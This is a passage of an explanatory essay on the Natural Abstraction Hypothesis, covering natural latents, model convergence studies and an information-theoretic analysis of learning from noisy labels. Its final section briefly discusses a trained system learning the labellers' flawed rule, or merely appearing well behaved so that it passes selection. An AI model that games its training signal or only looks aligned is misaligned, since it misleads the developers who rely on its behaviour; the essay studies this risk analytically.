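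Larger observables often help. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 each. This also improves the bounds, because the errors in their theorem grow with the number of observables.

For everyday concepts, it is harder to find the right pieces. You can't recognize a dog from one of its atoms, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. Requiring only that you can still recognize the dog after losing any one atom is far too lenient, since you could lose most of the atoms and still recognize it. Wentworth has considered requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to recognize the dog. But you can hide a message so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it while a single piece reveals nothing, and such constructions block the theorem he wants.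 Each piece would have to hold an enormous amount of information, so he suspects that limiting the size of the pieces would solve the problem. The right pieces are also hard to find for abusive messages, where the insult may depend on several words that are harmless separately.

Another difficulty is that people often use latents they can only estimate. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 essay by Wentworth and Lorell, suggested the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goosebumps. If both happen at about the same temperature, you can learn from either one nearly everything about the temperature that you could learn from the other. But you can't learn the exact temperature from either. Wentworth and Lorell call this kind of latent a *stochastic* natural latent, and the stricter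 kind, which you can read off either observable, *deterministic*. In this example, whether the room is warmer or colder than the point at which both things change is a deterministic natural latent.

They conjectured that this is true in general, and that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. Their 2025 essay contained a proof, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it that nobody could repair. *Natural Latents* had cited the result as a reason to use only deterministic latents, so Wentworth and Lorell added a correction to the online version. The translation theorems were unaffected, but it became unclear how many real concepts they covered.

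In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, which he produced by directing AI models for about a month. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified it. The theorem is that some deterministic latent always has a total error at most C times that of the best stochastic one, where C is the same number for all systems with two observables. The first proof gave C = 1,771, which is too large to be of much practical use, because a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits would guarantee only a deterministic latent with an error below 1.8 bits. Other contributors soon reduced C to 96, which lowers that bound to about 0.1 bits, and proved that C can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the smallest possible C is around 2.

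### Condensation

A forest of firs and acacias has no natural latent across all its trees. Two firs share features that acacias lack, such as the shape of their needles. A latent that mediates between the firs must include those features, but you can't infer them from an acacia. You would instead want one latent for what all trees share and others for what each species shares.

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the aims of Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation with those of Wentworth's work. It also contrasts the theory with Claude Shannon's information theory, which concentrates on how to encode information when you have to encode all of it. The goal in condensation is to store information so that you can answer a question about a few things without retrieving much about everything else.

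The theory attaches each latent to the set of observables it helps to explain. To score a model on a group of observables, you add up the information in every latent attached to at least one observable in the group. The best possible total is the amount of information in the group itself.

Suppose the green lines shared by the two artists' pictures contain 10 bits, and each artist's purple lines contain another 10. Each picture then contains 20 bits, and the pair contains 30. You could store the whole first picture as a shared latent and the second artist's purple lines separately. This is perfectly efficient if you want both pictures, but if you only want the second, you have to retrieve all 30 bits to get a 20-bit picture. If you instead store the green lines and the two sets of purple lines as three latents, you need 20 bits for either picture and 30 for both, which is the minimum possible.

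Eisenstat proved that two models with perfect scores must largely agree. For any set of observables, one model's latents for that set and for all larger sets containing it together determine the other model's corresponding latents, and vice versa. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one latent explains everything the observables share.

Condensation therefore gives a reason to expect separate concepts, which Wentworth's earlier theorems did not. But the conditions for a perfect score are demanding. Each latent must be readable from any single observable it helps explain, and the latents must have no connections beyond those the theory allows. Otherwise, information can leak from one concept into its neighbours, and Eisenstat's theorem for imperfect models guarantees only looser agreement. Someone also has to choose the observables.

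### Choosing the variables

That choice can determine whether a natural latent exists. Take again the two particles that are always on the same side of a central point, and suppose each is one metre from that point, plus or minus a small random error. The side is a natural latent between the two positions, because it can be inferred from either position and the remaining errors are independent. But it is not a natural latent between the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, because that distance carries no information about the side.

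Wentworth replied to Chan and colleagues that the world comes with a preferred way to divide it, because physical influences travel through neighbouring regions. Redescribing what happens inside one region doesn't change the latents. They can change only if the description mixes distant regions together, which an animal's senses generally don't do. Erik Jenner, one of Chan's co-authors, was not convinced, because physicists often describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre. This description mixes all the particles and seems reasonable.

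Wentworth's reply is fairly strong for creatures with eyes and hands. The preferred pieces are much less clear for a system that learns from text. The observables might be words, sentences or whole conversations, and physics doesn't determine which. The translation theorems assume that Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂, so they don't address this question.

### Soares and the finitely many windows

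Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had pursued similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a critical review of Wentworth's work in 2023. He shares Wentworth's hope that even a superintelligence would need to summarize ordinary things such as windows as we do, much as it would need to summarize a gas by its energy.

Soares examined Wentworth's theorem about resampling and found that it required infinitely many variables, whereas there are only finitely many windows. He also could not treat the infinite case as an approximation to a very large finite one, because in an example he built, the mutual information in the infinite case differed from the value that larger and larger finite cases approached. Physicists often ignore problems that arise only at infinity because their equations work well in finite cases. Soares complained that Wentworth's theorem instead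 worked at infinity but had problems in finite cases.

Soares also thought that some of the mathematics assumed what most needed explaining. Another of Wentworth's theorems assumes that a large set of observations has a small summary containing everything relevant to the latent. Soares agreed that such summaries are everywhere but wanted to know why, and Wentworth conceded that the lack of an explanation was "a great big gap".

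Wentworth also agreed when Chan and colleagues raised the problem of infinite limits, and later said the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems largely solve this part of the problem, since they apply to as few as two observables and give the errors in bits without taking a limit. They don't explain why small summaries are so common, because they describe only what follows if a natural latent exists.

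Soares expects that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include very many other abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its design, training and goals. None of the theorems rules this out.

### Computation and training

Even when a translation exists, it may be infeasible to compute. Suppose Bob scrambles X₁ with a cryptographic function that is practically impossible to reverse and uses the result as his latent. The result contains all the information in X₁, so it still mediates, and the theorem still guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of it. But computing that function could take longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth fully accepted this objection when Chan and colleagues raised it in 2023, and said his main subject of research had become how minds encode their concepts, which the 2025 theorems do not cover.

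There is also no theorem that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect it. A system that must pass the information behind its predictions through a narrow channel can save space by keeping only the smallest mediator. A system that must handle missing or faulty inputs should rely on information available in several places. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on the pressures a learner is under. A network with spare capacity could keep the whole first picture instead of only the green lines.

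Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof of the kind that is missing, but only for *deep linear networks*, a very simple class in which each layer only computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by the usual method of small random steps, end up with the same internal representation, apart from a rotation. Most equally good solutions don't have this property, so the agreement comes from the training method and not just from the task. However, the proof also suggests at least six ways in which the agreement can break down, and a shared representation isn't necessarily a natural latent.

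### Agreement on predictions and the choice of labels

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree about every probability for X₁ and X₂. A weak supervisor and a strong student usually disagree, which is why the student has a chance of improving on its supervisor. The theorems might still apply to the parts of the world that both predict well. If "abusive" were a natural latent there, and the student's latents explained the same connections, the student would have enough information to work out which messages are abusive.

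It might also have enough information to work out which messages the labellers would let through. The theorems deal only with whether one latent determines another, so they don't show which of the two the student would learn to use from ten thousand labels.

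## Whether trained models converge on the same concepts

No theorem shows that training produces natural latents, so researchers have to look inside trained models to find out whether it does. The best evidence for the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis would be learners with different designs, senses and experiences that still ended up with the same concepts. It would count against the hypothesis if two capable models did equally well on a wide range of tasks but nobody could translate their concepts into each other.

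Models might learn the same concepts as each other but not the ones people use. For example, two image classifiers could both rely on faint patterns that camera sensors leave in photographs and that no human notices. Two models could also represent the same things as similar without sharing individual concepts. If one model represents a gear's speed and temperature and another represents their sum and difference, both will represent the same gears as similar.

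### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*Representational convergence* occurs when separately trained models arrange the same inputs in similar ways internally. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become larger and more capable, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, models learn to represent the reality that produces them.

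Huh and colleagues expect models to converge, partly because few representations work well for many tasks. They also think that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions when several fit the data.

They support this with a proof about an idealized world made up of separate events. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. After ideal training, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

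similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the model treats them as similar. Suppose each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, both unique to that event. Any two pictures will then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences, so a model trained on either will learn the same similarities.

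Real pictures and sentences carry different information. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only to the extent that their sources carry the same information. They found that vision and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

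### Counting shared neighbours

One model may describe a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, so you can't compare the two lists directly. But you can compare which items each model treats as similar, which Huh and colleagues do with a *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. For example, the items could be five captioned photographs showing a cat on a beach, a dog on a beach, a cat on a sofa, a kitten in a basket and a lorry on a road.

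1. Give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and record the internal numbers for each item.
2. List each item's nearest neighbours in each model, say the nearest two. For the cat on the beach, the vision model's might be the dog on the beach and the cat on the sofa. The language model's might be the cat on the sofa and the kitten in the basket.
3. Divide the number of shared neighbours by the length of the list. The cat on the sofa is on both lists, so the score for this item is 1/2.
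4. Average over all the items. If the other four score 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 0, the overall score is 0.5.

A score of 0.5 in this case is no better than chance. Each photograph has only four possible neighbours, so two models that each picked two at random would share half their picks on average. With k neighbours and n items, the score expected by chance is k / (n − 1). Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and about a thousand items, so their chance score was about 0.01.

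Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on more of 19 test tasks also agreed more with each other. A second comparison, between vision models and language models, used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, two models share fewer than two nearest neighbours in ten, which is about 16 times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

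### Agreement that comes from size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can appear to agree more when they don't. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, and with thousands of numbers for only 1,024 items, some patterns in one model will match patterns in the other by chance. This has little effect on neighbour counts, but it inflates measures that compare all the similarities at once. Larger models also have more layers, and Huh and colleagues reported the best match between any pair of layers, one from each model. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and each pair is another chance to find a good match.

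To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Any agreement after shuffling must be luck. They did this many times to find a threshold that luck alone would exceed only 5% of the time, and treated it as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

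Anything below the threshold counts as 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a standard measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, although the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on an overall layout, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but much of the apparent global convergence was evidently an effect of model size.

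### Fifteen million pictures

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items may not be very near. If a collection has only a few cars, each car's neighbours will include the others in both models, because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

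*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. The average share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower figure is about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures. Many of the matches that remained in the largest collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

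Some decline is expected, because it is hard for any two models to choose the same ten items out of millions. But pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The comparison is a little unfair because some of these pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of one language model, but the gap is still far too large for the difficulty of the test to explain.

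When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours (150,000 per item in a collection of 15 million), the score hardly changed as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree about broad categories, such as which pictures show vehicles, but not about which vehicles are most alike.

More detailed captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. They also checked whether the models ranked all the distances between items in the same order. By this measure, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision models did.

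These rankings show less clearly than the neighbour counts where the models disagree. Within a single category, a vision model and a language model agreed 77–85% as much as two vision models did. For distances between whole categories, the figure was about 84%, so agreement was not noticeably worse on the finer distinctions.

The original trend may also have stopped. Koepke and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with 55 language models, and the newest ones matched vision models less closely than their scores on reasoning tests would have predicted. The trend partly continued for tests of common sense and next-word prediction. The study used existing vision models throughout, so better vision models might have allowed a closer match.

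### Which items are related and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up the scale of their measures with the kind of information the measures used. Their local measure used only the identity of the neighbours, while their global measures used distances or other quantities. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that does not compare distances. It is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models have in common.

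On this measure, more capable models did agree more, even after Gröger et al.'s correction. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. On the most lenient setting, a link whose length differed by 10% kept 91% of its weight, and global agreement fell to 83% of its original value. On a stricter setting, the same link kept 39% of its weight, and agreement fell to 35%. The stricter the setting, the less agreement increased with capability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

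The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. An item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, so at least half of the tree's links are local. The almost perfect correlation between the two scores across the 204 pairs of models is therefore unsurprising.

The three groups agree that the models' distances don't match closely. Gröger and colleagues think the important division is between local and global structure, while You and colleagues think it is between relationships and distances. Koepke and colleagues object that Gröger and colleagues' local measure isn't local, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is already coarse. You and colleagues used the same measure and the same 1,024 items, so their results have the same weakness. Koepke and colleagues have the strongest case on how closely vision and language models agree, because only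 they tested a much larger collection.

### Translating without a dictionary

Language models seem to agree with each other in much more detail. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that summarizes a whole text, which search software uses to find similar texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text embedded by both. This is like lining up two unlabelled maps of a country using only the pattern of the towns, which works only if the patterns match.

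Jha and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trained the translator to produce embeddings that the second network would classify as real. The translator also had to preserve the similarities between texts and to recover the original embedding after translating it and then translating it back. They then tested the translator on new passages. For models built on different base models, the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was about zero.

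Three of the models shared a base model, BERT, and for them the success rate was at least 99% without translation, probably because they inherited most of their arrangement from BERT. Agreement between related models is therefore poor evidence of convergence.

The method did much worse on medical records, where the success rate for models with different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. This may be because the translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia passages. The method also did poorly with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, and its success rate never exceeded 35% when translating into CLIP's embeddings. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. The successes still show that text models with similar training objectives can arrange ordinary English in very similar ways.

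### Individual features

Similarity scores can't show whether two models share individual concepts, but there is some direct evidence of shared features in vision models. In a 2023 study cited by Huh and colleagues, Amil Dravid and others found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of separately trained models. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of features.

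If models had one natural set of features, two dictionaries for the same model should have mostly the same entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries learned from different amounts of a single model's activity. Only 2% of the features in a dictionary trained on 5 million words or word fragments closely matched features in one trained on 500 million. For a dictionary trained on 50 million, the figure was 29%. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data were nearly as good at rebuilding the model's activity.

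Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which two dictionaries trained on the same data had substantially different features because their random starting settings differed. One later study found that these unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and fall within small groups of directions that do recur. The dictionaries may represent the same information, but the choice of features is partly arbitrary, just as a location can be described using north and east or using north-east and north-west.

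Several models can be made to share a dictionary. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models from different developers. It explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as separate dictionaries did. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that a shared dictionary for another group of four models kept 93.8–98.8% of the usefulness of separate ones.

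Ognev and colleagues showed that one set of features can describe all four models with little loss. They could also add new models later without changing their dictionary, which would be hard to explain if the models had little in common. But they trained the dictionary to use the same features for every model, so the result doesn't show that the models would have arrived at those features independently. There is good evidence, then, that a shared set of features exists, but not that it is the only one.

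### The same answers by different routes

Two networks can also give the same answers without sharing features. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on simple mathematical operations, including addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks solved this by turning each number into a rotation. In a 12-hour version, one network might turn 30 degrees for each hour and another 150, and both would be right. The networks all used the same general method, but the rotations each one learned depended on its random starting point.

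Akarsh Kumar and colleagues published a more worrying example in 2025, comparing pairs of networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair had evolved over many generations as people selected images they liked, and the other had learned to reproduce the final image through standard training. In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. In the trained network, changes to the weights tend to distort the picture in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues call its internal organization *fractured*, because it splits one concept among unrelated parts, and *entangled*, because it mixes separate concepts together.

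In both studies, though, each network learned only one narrow task, whereas Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in models that do many different things. A network can draw a single skull, for example, without a general concept of a mouth.

### Agreement with people

Colour allows a fairly direct comparison with human judgement, because researchers have measured how far apart people perceive colours to be. Huh and colleagues took 20 colour words and found that language models arrange them in roughly the way people perceive the colours. They then counted how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and this produced roughly the same arrangement.

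The result doesn't show that models draw the boundaries between colours where people do. Two learners can agree that turquoise lies between blue and green and still disagree about what to call it. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) provides some evidence about boundaries, since it found that a translation model trained only on text arranged colour words in a way that fits a well-known account of the order in which languages acquire them. The paper's explanation is that human perception has shaped the vocabulary of the world's languages, so a model can pick up its effects from text.

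Huh and colleagues cite evidence that vision models often agree with people about which images look similar, even when the models were not trained to imitate human perception. If brains and models converge on the same representation, larger models and models trained on more varied tasks should match recordings of brain activity more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses these predictions to test the Platonic hypothesis. But Huh and colleagues also cite a study of the brain's visual system in which a model's training data strongly affected how closely it matched brain activity.

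### Shared data or a shared world

Most language models learn from overlapping internet text, so their agreement may reflect shared data rather than the structure of the world. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping data would be enough to explain agreement about broad categories.

Comparing vision models with language models only partly avoids this problem, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. For example, they both photograph and write about birthday cakes with candles. The colour experiment also depends on human choices, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to prefer AI systems that behave like people, so the field may have favoured human-like models when other kinds would have worked.

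The shuffling test doesn't help here because it rules out chance but not a shared source. Theory also suggests that the data matter a great deal. In the simple linear networks analysed in *How are linear representations learned?*, the inputs and training targets determine how consistently the trained network represents a concept, and the starting weights have no effect. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a similarity score depends on the test data as well as the models.

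Some of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis may reflect differences in training data more than in capability. Of the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, 60 used one of two standard designs and differed mainly in their training images, many of which were artificial. Models trained on real photographs would probably do better on the test tasks, and they would also have more in common with each other.

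Experiments in simulated environments avoid human text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares models trained to predict the same environment and reports some convergence, limited by the models' designs. But because these models share an environment, they also share much of their data. A better test would compare a model trained on human photographs with one trained on a different source, such as recordings from sensors drifting through the ocean or hanging in a forest, and check whether both had a concept like "fish" or "tree".

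Philosophers also dispute what the agreement between models shows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models agree but denies that they are converging on reality itself, since a set of statistics about events is not a representation that a model could come to share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may come from accidental correlations. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis requires the agreement to come from the world's structure and not just from what people chose to record, though it does not require Plato's metaphysics.

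### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence for convergence is strongest for models trained on the same kind of data. Two text models, or two vision models, often match in considerable detail in which items they represent as similar. Between vision models and language models, the evidence supports a match on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. Because the models' training data overlap so much, it is still unclear how much of either kind of match would remain between learners trained on very different data.

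Human-compatibility has moderate support, mainly from experiments on colour and visual similarity, though the same doubt about data applies. The claim that models share individual concepts has the weakest support, because researchers can't yet reliably recover the same features twice from a single model. All these experiments measure whether summaries match, so none directly tests abstractability, the claim that a small summary of a system contains everything about it that matters far away.

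For the company with the abusive messages, the fine distinctions matter most. The intended concept, "abusive", and the labellers' rule, "abusive unless the insult is slang", give the same answer for nearly every message. Two models could give all ten thousand messages almost identical neighbours even if only one had a separate feature for slang insults. That difference would barely affect their similarity scores, which also can't show which of the two rules fine-tuning would make easier to read from the model.

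## The argument from natural concepts to learning from noisy labels

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives an argument for expecting the company's model to learn the intended concept and not the labellers' rule. His subject is much larger than abusive messages, since he asks whether AI systems might end up with human values even if researchers never find a special method for instilling them. But he notes that the same reasoning applies to other training tasks, and it is easier to check on a smaller concept. It has three premises and a conclusion:

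1. Pretraining gives the model a simple internal feature for the intended concept.
2. A model that answers with that feature will match the labels well.
3. The labels are too noisy for the model to do better by modelling the people who produced them.
4. The model therefore uses the intended concept to predict the labels.

Developers normally treat labels as a *proxy* for what they want, meaning an imperfect substitute that is easier to collect. In Wentworth's story, the model instead uses what the developers want as "a proxy for our proxy".

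For this to work, the labels have to fall within what Wentworth calls a *window*. They must be good enough for the model to tell which of its concepts to use, but bad enough that it can't work out how the labels were produced. He warns that the window may not exist. In 2020, he guessed that there was a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple feature for human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would lead a system to use it. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which fits his overall guess of about 10%.

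Wentworth expects most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would reveal the difference between the objective and what people want. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well. But choosing which systems to keep is also a kind of labelling, and a system that only looks well behaved would pass. Wentworth thinks the plan is most likely to fail this way, even if nothing in the system intends to deceive anyone.

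### Simple, abstract, salient and natural

The word "simple" in the argument is easy to confuse with three other properties that a concept might have.

- A *simple* rule takes few symbols to state in some given language. "The message has an even number of letters" is simple for any program that can count letters.
- An *abstract* concept leaves out detail. "Has a prime number of atoms" reduces any object to a yes or a no, which discards nearly everything about it, but nobody has a use for the answer.
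- A *salient* concept is one that a learner readily uses. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a study of the language model GPT-3 by Si and others. When the labels were ambiguous, GPT-3 tended to take them to be about a text's sentiment and not its topic. It knew about topics too, but sentiment was more salient.
- A *natural* concept is one that many different learners arrive at, such as "tree".

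A natural concept isn't necessarily simple in every language. "Tree" is natural, but nobody can write a short rule for recognizing trees from the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A simple concept can also be unnatural, like the even-letter rule, which no one would expect an alien to have thought of.

Wentworth's argument depends on how simple a rule is when stated in terms of the features the model already has. The *relative description length* of a rule is the number of bits needed to specify it using those features. If a model has a million features, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. If one of the features is "abusive", the intended concept takes about 20 bits to specify, however complicated abuse would be to define from scratch.

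If the model has no such feature, the concept has to be built from other features. Plato, for example, is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by bringing him a plucked chicken. A model with features for "feathers" and "two legs" but not for "human" would need an extra clause to exclude the chicken and more clauses for other exceptions, and each clause would add bits to the description.

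The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis implies that if "abusive" is a natural concept, a well-trained predictor should have a feature for it, so its relative description length will be short. But naturalness and short description length don't always go together. A model could contain all the information about a natural concept, but scattered so that specifying the concept takes thousands of bits. It could also have a ready-made feature for something unnatural, such as a quirk of one website's formatting, which would make any rule based on that quirk short.

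### Fewer labels from more observations

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, restated the argument in a review posted under *Alignment By Default*. Her version doesn't assume that the learner is a neural network. The learner tries to predict a long stream of observations and only occasionally receives a label. If the rule behind the labels is complicated, learning it directly takes many labels, but it may be short to describe given a good model of whatever produces the observations. The learner can then get most of what it needs from the observations and use the labels only for the rest.

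In Kosoy's restatement, unlabelled data about life on Earth could reduce the number of labels needed to learn human values, or let a learner generalize better from the same number. She was confident that somebody could make this rigorous. Wentworth agreed with the restatement.

Kosoy nevertheless thought the essay too optimistic. Unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero, and the learner must still assume something about how the labels relate to what people want. If that assumption is wrong, a better model of the world won't correct it. Her restatement explains how a learner could acquire a complicated concept from few labels, but the same explanation applies equally well to the labeller's rule, which may also have a short description for a learner that knows a lot about labellers.

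### The window in numbers

To compare the two rules, it helps to imagine a learner that looks for the shortest description of its labels. This idea is called *minimum description length*. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe its most direct form, the *two-part code*:

total bits = bits to specify the rule + bits to record the labels, given the rule

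The second part is short if the rule predicts the labels well, because it only has to record the rule's errors. Using the two-part code is equivalent to comparing probabilities as in the earlier example with 100 labels, except that each extra bit in the rule halves its prior probability.

Suppose that labellers mark half of all messages as abusive and that 20% of their labels are wrong. Without a rule, each label takes one bit to record. With a rule that disagrees with a share e of the labels, each one takes on average

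h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits. This quantity is the *binary entropy*. The intended concept disagrees with 20% of the labels, and h(0.2) is 0.722, so using it saves 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits per label. If the concept costs 20 bits to specify, it pays for itself after 20 / 0.278, or about 72 labels. A concept that costs 2,000 bits, perhaps because the model has to build it out of a hundred features, needs about 7,200 labels.

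Worse labels raise this edge of the window a lot. If 40% of the labels are wrong, each one saves only 0.029 bits, and even the 20-bit concept needs about 690 labels. If half are wrong, the labels contain no information about the concept.

Now suppose that the labeller's rule costs 200 bits more than the intended concept and explains half of the errors. It disagrees with only 10% of the labels, and h(0.1) is 0.469. Compared with the intended concept, it saves 0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253 bits per label, so it makes up for its extra 200 bits after about 790 labels. The total lengths, in bits, are:

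| Number of labels | No rule | Intended concept (20 bits) | Labeller's rule (220 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 56 | 243 |
| 200 | 200 | 164 | 314 |
| 500 | 500 | 381 | 454 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 742 | 689 |

With 50 labels, the shortest description uses no rule. With 200 or 500, it uses the intended concept, and with 1,000 it uses the labeller's rule. The intended concept gives the shortest description from about 72 labels to about 790.

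If the errors are purely random, the window never closes, because listing the wrong labels takes 0.722 bits per label, exactly as many as the list saves. If the errors are fully systematic and the extra clause still takes 200 bits, the labeller's rule saves the full 0.722 bits per label and gives a shorter total description after about 277 labels.

The same arithmetic shows when there is no window. Suppose the intended concept again takes 2,000 bits to describe, while the labeller's rule takes 2,200 bits and explains half of the errors. The labeller's rule saves 0.531 bits per label compared with no rule, so it shortens the total description after about 4,100 labels, whereas the intended concept does so only after 7,200. The intended concept therefore never gives the shortest description, whatever the number of labels. With these error rates, the window exists only if the labeller's extra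 clause takes at least 91% as many bits as the intended concept. If the errors are fully systematic, the clause must take at least 2.6 times as many.

So the intended concept has to be short, and the labellers' quirks have to be long by comparison. For a model with a feature for slang, "abusive, unless the insult is slang" takes perhaps 42 bits to state, 20 for each feature and a couple for "unless". If ignorance of slang explains every wrong label, this rule has saved as many bits as it takes to state after 42 labels. The intended concept needs 72 labels to do the same, so the company has no window in which the model would learn it.

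A real network may not behave like this ideal learner. For example, it may train until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) analyses a learner that always picks the shortest program that fits all its labels exactly. With random errors, this learner does worse than one that balances fit against length, but still better than guessing. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (2025) builds on an older result by Grünwald and Langford, which implies that even the balanced two-part code can still perform somewhat worse because it overfits, however many labels it receives. The claim that random errors never close the window therefore holds for the comparison between the two rules, but it doesn't guarantee that random errors won't harm a learner's performance.

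### How short pretraining makes a concept

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to estimate description lengths in real models. It measures how many bits it takes to record a set of labels for someone who has the model's internal representations of the inputs. One way to do this is to divide the labelled examples into blocks. The researcher trains a probe on the first block and counts the bits needed to record the second block's labels given the probe's predictions. The second block is then added to the training data, and the process repeats for the remaining blocks. If the feature is easy to read, the probe soon becomes accurate and the later blocks need very few bits. Unlike an ordinary probe's accuracy, the number of bits also reflects how hard the information is to extract.

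*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) used this method on language models pretrained on different amounts of text. More text shortened the total description, and most of the reduction came within the first 100 million words. This supports the premise that pretraining reduces the information needed to specify concepts.

The total also includes the bits due to wrong predictions, so the paper separated out the part that describes the probe itself, which is closer to what the argument needs. On many tasks this part began to shrink once the model had enough pretraining data, but on others it didn't, and the paper drew no firm conclusion. It was generally smallest for networks with no pretraining, presumably because a probe stays simple when there is nothing for it to learn. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) found that for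 some tasks a simpler model's features are a better starting point than BERT's, so a more powerful predictor doesn't automatically make every concept shorter to describe.

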